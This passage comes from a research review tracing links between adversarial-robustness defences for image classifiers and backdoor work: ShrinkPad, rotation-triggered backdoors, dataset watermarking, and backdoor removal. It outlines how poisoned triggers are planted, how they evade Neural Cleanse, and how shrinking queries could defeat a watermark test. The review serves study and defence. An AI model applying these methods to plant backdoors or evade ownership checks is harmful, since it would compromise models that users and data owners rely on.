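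On the vertical axis, Xu and colleagues plot logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities, whereas Li and colleagues plot the probabilities. Probabilities level off as they approach 0 or 1. With two classes, a lead of 10 in the logits becomes a lead of 0.9999 in probability, and a lead of 5 still gives 0.987, so a probability plot would look almost flat even though the logit lead had halved.

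Logits have the opposite weakness, because their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by 100 makes every slope 100 times steeper without changing any predictions. When Yu and colleagues did this to an undefended network, a standard measure of sharpness rose from 22.7 to 109.6, and dividing the logits by 100 reduced it to 0.095. Only the sign of D is comparable between models, and it indicates only whether the model is right at the points on the grid.

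### Two directions out of thousands

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so a plot covers only a tiny part of the neighbourhood. The choice of directions therefore matters a great deal, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues say whether theirs are random or come from an attack.

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, an FGSM step raises a linear loss by about 0.95 if every gradient value has size 0.01. If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical change in loss is 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The surface is 55 times steeper in the attack direction than in a typical random one, so a plot along two random directions would make this vulnerable model look flat.

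Real networks behave similarly. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that random perturbations five times as large as a successful adversarial one typically fooled the network on fewer than 5% of images. Yu and colleagues therefore plotted both random and adversarial directions. The decision surface of their adversarially trained MNIST model stayed flat in both, up to a distance of about 0.3, the ε used in training. This is better evidence for a plateau than a plot with unspecified directions, but it covers only a few planes.

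Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues (2020) tested flatness more directly in *Likelihood Landscapes*. They studied a related surface, which shows the probability the model assigns to an image regardless of its class, and measured its average steepness over random planes. Stronger adversarial training made the surface flatter and the model more robust. They then trained networks specifically to be flat. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 scored −659.5 for flatness, where zero is perfectly flat, compared with −1,055.0 for an adversarially trained one. But the network trained for flatness had an accuracy of 11.07% under PGD, compared with 57.48% for the adversarially trained one. In the direction of an FGSM attack, the adversarially trained network's surface was much flatter.

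Flatness in a plot is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the plot includes the directions an attacker would use. This doesn't refute LFR, which penalises the steepest point it can find rather than an average over random planes.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on two-dimensional plots. It searches for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary lies close to a CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary network, the perturbation needed to reach the boundary was still hard to see in the fiftieth direction. The network is therefore vulnerable in far more than one or two directions, although 50 is less than 2% of the image's 3,072 dimensions.

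Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training moves the boundary further away and makes it straighter. The difference in curvature was smaller in random directions than in adversarial ones. Their result supports a version of the flatness claim in which "flat" means that the boundary doesn't bend. But the loss can still rise steeply across a straight boundary, so the finding is at least as close to the linearity account as to LFR's.

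### Regional adversarial training

Two years after LFR, Li co-authored a defence that favours a sloping decision surface over a flat one. Regional adversarial training (RAT), by Song and colleagues, runs PGD on each training image and records two points on the attack's path: the first that fools the model and the last. It picks a random point between these two, then chooses a point on the line from the image through that random point, anywhere from the image itself to twice the random point's distance from it.

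The training label depends on the distance from the image. At the image itself, the target probability of the correct class is 1. At the chosen point between the two PGD points, it is 0.55, and each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes has 0.05. At twice that distance, all ten classes have a target of 0.1. This trains the model to be less confident the more the image changes.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Benign accuracy (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
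|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.92 | 47.74 | 48.64 |
| AT with regional sampling | 87.67 | 52.59 | 50.87 |
| RAT (sampling and distance-based labels) | 93.17 | 70.57 | 65.34 |

The soft labels account for most of the improvement, raising accuracy under PGD by 18 points, compared with 5 for the sampling. But they also change the cross-entropy loss that PGD maximizes, so part of the gain could come from a less informative gradient. The results on other datasets are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, RAT beats adversarial training by 12.7 points under PGD but by only 3.5 under Carlini–Wagner. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gains are 8.3 and 2.9 points.

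Song and colleagues offer three checks against gradient masking:

- Attacks with many steps do more damage than one-step attacks. FGSM leaves 77.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PGD leaves 70.57%.
- White-box attacks do more damage than black-box attacks, which see only the model's outputs.
- Accuracy falls as ε grows.

A masked model can pass the first check. The distilled MNIST model of Yu and colleagues kept 97.3% accuracy under FGSM and 97.1% under PGD, which is the expected order, but Carlini–Wagner reduced its accuracy to zero. RAT passes the second check only because Carlini–Wagner lowers its accuracy to 65.54% in the main comparison. The black-box attack lowers it to 69.70%, slightly below the accuracy under PGD, although that attack was run on only 1,000 test images and the difference is within sampling error. The third check would expose only severe masking. Together, the checks make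 a complete failure like that of the distilled model unlikely, but they can't establish how much of the 70.57% reflects real robustness.

These figures come from the 2021 preprint. The 2024 journal version has Aoyang Zhou in place of Yichen Yang among the authors.

### AutoAttack and the present scores

Since 2020, researchers have had a standard test for this problem. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that the inventors of a defence can't choose a weak configuration by accident. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

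- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits doesn't affect.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The second and fourth attacks address the weakness that made distillation look strong.

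None of the LFR, SRT and RAT preprints reports an AutoAttack score, and RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for AutoAttack, doesn't list the three methods. Among the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models trained without additional images, the best keeps 58.09% accuracy. RAT also used only the standard training set, and even its Carlini–Wagner score is more than seven points higher. A lead that large from a network of moderate size suggests that AutoAttack would lower RAT's figure considerably.

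In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on benign images, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. Bunzel gives a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28% for a modified version of the same network, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% because an attack adapted to the modification lowered its accuracy further. AutoAttack scores, too, are upper limits on accuracy under attack. The mean score across the 98 robust models Bunzel counts is 53.44%.

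Defences based on the geometry of the loss have had mixed results on the same leaderboard. Local linearization, the rival method that Xu and colleagues argued against, keeps 52.84% accuracy under attack, almost the same as TRADES at 53.08% and well above the original adversarial training at 44.04%. Penalising the curvature of the loss keeps 38.50%, and regularizing the network's input gradients keeps 0.26%.

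## From perturbed images to backdoors and dataset protection

The trigger paper appeared 24 days after SRT. Both papers transform images and check whether a model's output changes. A change means the defence has failed in SRT but worked in the trigger paper, where the original output is the one the attacker wants.

### The same transformations in the defender's hands

In SRT's general neighbourhood, Li and colleagues limit how far a transformed image may lie from the original. In the revised version of the trigger paper, Li and colleagues place a similar limit on the parameters θ of the transformation:

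Θ = { θ : dist(θ, I) < ε }

I is the identity transformation, which leaves an image unchanged. The distance now measures how far the transformation is from I. For rotations, the two definitions are equivalent, because SRT also measures a rotation by its angle.

SRT trains against the worst transformation in the set, while the trigger paper draws transformations at random and tests whether the trigger still works. If ten shifts are possible and the prediction stays the same under nine of them, SRT still counts the image as unstable, because an adversarial attacker will pick the tenth. A backdoor attacker would be content with a 90% success rate, because the model's user transforms the image without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

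The trigger paper cites a 2019 study of rotations and shifts by Engstrom and colleagues, but not SRT. It is still a fairly safe inference that the definition came from SRT, given the dates, the shared authors and the matching symbols.

### What happens when a trigger moves

Li and colleagues trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. With the square in its usual place, the attack success rate was 100%. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the rate to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not.

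A user who doesn't know where a trigger is can still move it by moving the whole image. The proposed defence, ShrinkPad, shrinks each test image by a few pixels and restores its size with a randomly placed black border. This shifts the trigger and changes its appearance, because shrinking blends neighbouring pixels. A simpler option is to flip the image horizontally. The table gives results for VGG-19 under BadNets and a label-consistent attack, which poisons only images that already belong to the target class so that no label looks wrong.

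| Treatment of test images | Benign accuracy, BadNets model (%) | ASR, BadNets (%) | ASR, label-consistent attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 100 | 95.6 |
| Flip | 91.0 | 1.1 | 95.7 |
| ShrinkPad, 1 pixel | 88.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | 88.7 | 22.7 | 67.1 |
| ShrinkPad, 3 pixels | 88.7 | 2.6 | 19.8 |
| ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | 87.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

Flipping reduces accuracy less than shrinking does and stops BadNets equally well. It has no effect on the label-consistent attack, because that attack's trigger looks the same when mirrored. Shrinking by four pixels works against both attacks but lowers the BadNets model's benign accuracy by 4.3 points.

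Fine-pruning, an older defence that removes neurons and then retrains the network, did better than ShrinkPad against BadNets on VGG-19, with an ASR of 0.7% and 91.3% benign accuracy, but it lowered benign accuracy to 72.6% against the label-consistent attack. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, needed about 30,000 seconds on VGG-19. The transformations take almost no time and require neither extra data nor access to the weights. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), a workshop paper by the same group without Wu, therefore recommends them to people who use somebody else's model through an online interface.

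Random pixel noise was not an effective substitute for spatial transformations. Noise strong enough to reduce ResNet-34's benign accuracy to 36.4% left the BadNets ASR at 100%, and changes in hue, contrast, brightness or saturation had little effect. The SRT experiments had shown a similar difference between pixel and spatial changes.

An attacker who expects spatial transformations can prepare for them by training the attack on transformed images. Attacks trained this way kept an ASR of at least 90.9% under four-pixel ShrinkPad, but they weakened sharply when the user shrank the images by more than the training had covered. Adversarial training has a comparable limit, since it prepares a model only for perturbations up to the ε used in training.

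One experiment used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern optimised to fool a clean model on most images, as the backdoor trigger. Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate at 100% on both networks. Four-pixel ShrinkPad reduced it to 12.4% on VGG-19 and 6.2% on ResNet-34.

### A rotation as the trigger

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) based the attack in *BATT* on the idea that if moving an image can deactivate a backdoor, a movement might also activate one. (The first author is Tong Xu, not the Jia Xu of the LFR paper.) They cite the physical-world paper and write that they explore its findings "from another side", so this link to earlier work is documented.

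The trigger is a rotation by 16 degrees. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model classifies upright pictures with 90.35% accuracy, against 92.26% for a clean model, but assigns 99.70% of pictures rotated by 16 degrees to the target class. A shift of six pixels works almost as well, with an attack success rate of 99.66%. The attack also worked on phone photographs of real traffic signs, although nearby angles sometimes activated the backdoor too.

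The rotation attack has no suspicious patch for defences to find. Against it, Neural Cleanse reconstructed meaningless patterns on a traffic-sign dataset. Neural attention distillation, which tries to erase a backdoor by training the model to imitate a cleaner copy of itself, reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 0.21% on that dataset but left that of the rotation attack at 99.99%.

SRT would be interesting to test because its spatial version trains on rotations of up to 30 degrees. Its stability term would penalise the model for changing its prediction at 16 degrees, while the poisoned labels would reward that change. Xu and colleagues test neither SRT nor ShrinkPad. Shrinking alone would probably not help much, since it doesn't change the picture's angle.

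### PGD as a tool for hiding and for attack

A second possible line of descent starts before SRT, with mapping distortion. There, Li and colleagues use PGD to hide one class's features in a picture of another class. Take a photograph of a car and one of a dog. The procedure starts from the dog and changes its pixels in small steps to reduce

‖ f(x) − f(car) ‖

where f(x) is the network's internal description of an image, taken from its second-to-last layer. The result still looks like a dog, but the network processes it much as it would the car, and the stored label is "car". It is in effect a targeted adversarial example, labelled with the class that it makes the network see.

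A new model can learn from such data because networks rely partly on patterns that people don't notice. The idea behind mapping distortion comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit features that are useful for prediction but easily changed. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on altered CIFAR-10 images classified 85.52% of ordinary test images correctly. Training on two different altered versions of the dataset together raised this to 89.04%. On a set of 1,000 people's faces, the figures were 83.04% and 84.67%.

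The protection is limited, however. Someone who steals the face dataset sees real faces with the wrong names, but can still use it to train a recogniser that works on new photographs, just as the owner can.

In April 2020, Bai and colleagues used PGD to attack deep hashing, a method of image search. A hashing system gives each image a short binary code and returns the images whose codes are most similar to the query's. The attack perturbs a query image so that its code approaches a representative code for a class the attacker chooses. Each bit of the representative code is the most common value at that position among the codes of several images from the class. The results were measured by mean average precision for the target class, which reflects how well the returned images match that class. With 64-bit codes on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the attack raised this score from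 1.98% for ordinary queries to 82.10%.

The perturbation limit was 0.032, almost the same as the 0.031 that SRT defends against. The papers show that Li moved from defence to attack within a few weeks, using the same optimiser, but not that the idea for the attack came from work on the defence.

### A watermark for datasets

In October 2020, Li used backdoors to protect datasets. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses datasets that anyone may download, but only for academic or educational purposes. The publisher can't hide the data, so it needs a way to show that a company has trained a commercial model on it.

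Their method plants a backdoor through 5% of the images, and the publisher can test a model for it using only the output probabilities. For an image from another class, let p be the probability of the target class without the trigger and q the probability with it. The publisher compares p and q on 100 such images and concludes that the model used the dataset if a paired t-test supports

q ≥ p + 0.5

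at the 5% significance level. If the trigger typically raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, the difference of 0.88 is well above the required 0.5. The margin ensures that a small but consistent effect of the trigger on a clean model isn't enough for an accusation.

Li and colleagues tested two networks and four watermark designs on each of two datasets. Benign accuracy fell by at most 1.43 percentage points. The share of triggered images assigned to the target class ranged from 74.01% to 99.51%, and the test detected the watermark in every trial. The paper reports no trials on models trained without watermarked data, so it gives no measured false positive rate.

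The trigger paper points to another weakness. In its experiments, four-pixel ShrinkPad reduced the success rate of BadNets, one of the attacks that Li and colleagues use as a watermark, from 100% to 1.6%. A company could probably make the test fail by shrinking and padding every query, though it would lose a few points of accuracy. The watermark paper cites the trigger paper but doesn't try this countermeasure. A publisher could respond by making the watermark robust to transformations, as an attacker can with a backdoor.

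Honest users' models also acquire the backdoor, so anyone who learns the trigger can make those models output the target label. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022), which Li co-wrote, addresses this by making triggered images cause errors without a fixed target class, so someone who knows the trigger can no longer choose the output.

Mapping distortion looks like a precursor of the watermark. Both alter a dataset in advance, give some images labels that don't match their appearance, and keep the data usable for training. In the revised mapping-distortion paper, Li and colleagues remark that the owner could detect a leak if someone used the distorted mapping, but they never test this.

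The case that the watermark derives directly from mapping distortion is nevertheless weak. That revision was for a 2021 conference, so the remark may be later than the watermark. Mapping distortion also alters every image to conceal information, while the watermark leaves 95% of the images untouched and openly readable. Li and colleagues don't cite mapping distortion in the watermark paper and write that they know of no earlier work on their problem. In 2022, *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* still listed the backdoor watermark as the only existing method for protecting open datasets. The watermark's documented sources are BadNets and other poisoning attacks.

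### Shared formulas in the backdoor survey

The clearest textual evidence of continuity is in the first version of the backdoor survey, from July 2020. Li and colleagues introduce the classifier, the image space and the predicted label in nearly the same words as in SRT. They also repeat SRT's definition of standard risk almost word for word. Their general description of a poisoning attack is a weighted sum of risks, like SRT's objective, but with three terms:

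minimise R_s + λ₁ · R_b + λ₂ · R_p

R_s is the standard risk on the untouched images. R_b, the backdoor risk, is the share of triggered images that the model fails to assign to the target class, so an ASR of 97% means a backdoor risk of 0.03. R_p is the share of poisoned images that a person or a program would recognise as malicious. As in SRT, smooth losses replace these risks during training.

The purpose has changed completely, because an attacker wants to minimize this sum. The shared wording does not prove that robustness research led to the backdoor work, since authors often reuse their notation, and SRT refers to TRADES for the definition of standard risk. But the practice of treating separate aims as separate risks with adjustable weights clearly carried over.

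The survey also comes close to stating a motive when it calls adversarial and backdoor learning equally important and says that research on backdoors "falls far behind". It gives this as a reason to review the field, not to explain Li's own choice, though an under-studied neighbouring field is an obvious attraction for a doctoral student. Li wrote the SRT paper, the trigger paper and the survey as an intern at Tencent.

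Li and colleagues also stress that the two attacks work differently. Adversarial examples exploit differences between how models and people process an image, while backdoors exploit the excess learning capacity of large networks, which can memorise a link between a trigger and a label alongside the intended task. On that view, there is no particular reason to expect a defence against one to stop the other.

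### Adversarial training against backdoors

A later version of the survey cites experiments by Weng and colleagues in which adversarial training made models more vulnerable to backdoors. One plausible explanation is that adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns but not on a conspicuous trigger. Perturbation size also matters. Setting a black pixel to the mid-grey of the trigger paper's square changes its value by about 0.5, or 16 times the usual limit of 0.031, so ordinary adversarial training never produces such a pattern.

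A modified form of adversarial training can remove backdoors from a finished model. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, reverse the order of the maximum and the average:

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of [ average over images of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

A single δ now has to mislead the model on many images at once, as a fixed trigger does, instead of each image having its own worst perturbation. The update then trains the model to ignore that pattern. The method needs only a small set of clean images. In tests against eleven attacks on two datasets, Zeng and colleagues found it comparable to the best of six other defences and usually better.

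The perturbation may still expose some other weakness and leave the backdoor in place. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats clean training, backdoor training and unlearning as three successive tasks. It concludes that to make the network forget the backdoor task, the perturbation used in unlearning should closely match the backdoor's features while preserving the main content of the image. Adversarial training can therefore help against backdoors, provided the attack step searches for something resembling the trigger.

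Li returned to adversarial perturbations as a co-author of a different kind of backdoor defence. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Burn*, measure how far an image must move before a model changes its prediction. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the decision boundary is

d(x) = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂

The numerator is the size of the model's score for x, and the denominator is the steepness of that score. A score of 2 with a steepness of 4 gives a distance of 0.5. For a deep network, the attack estimates the steepness from gradients and moves the image in steps until the prediction changes.

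On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.571 for clean images and ranged from 0.858 to 2.812 for poisoned images across seven backdoor attacks. When the perturbation changed the prediction on a poisoned image, the new prediction was usually the image's correct class. Burn uses the distance to find suspicious training images and the new prediction to correct their labels, then fine-tunes the model on the repaired data.

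A broad region of stable predictions around an image was a sign of robustness in the LFR and SRT papers, but Su and colleagues treat an unusually large distance to the decision boundary as a warning sign, because the trigger makes the prediction harder to change. The averages don't show how well this distance separates individual images. The least conspicuous attack on CIFAR-10 had a mean distance only 1.5 times that of clean images, so some overlap is likely.

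Burn resembles Li's early work on decision surfaces, but the idea that it grew out of that work is again an inference. Li is third of its nine authors, the corresponding author is Jie Zhang, and other groups had already used adversarial perturbations to remove backdoors.
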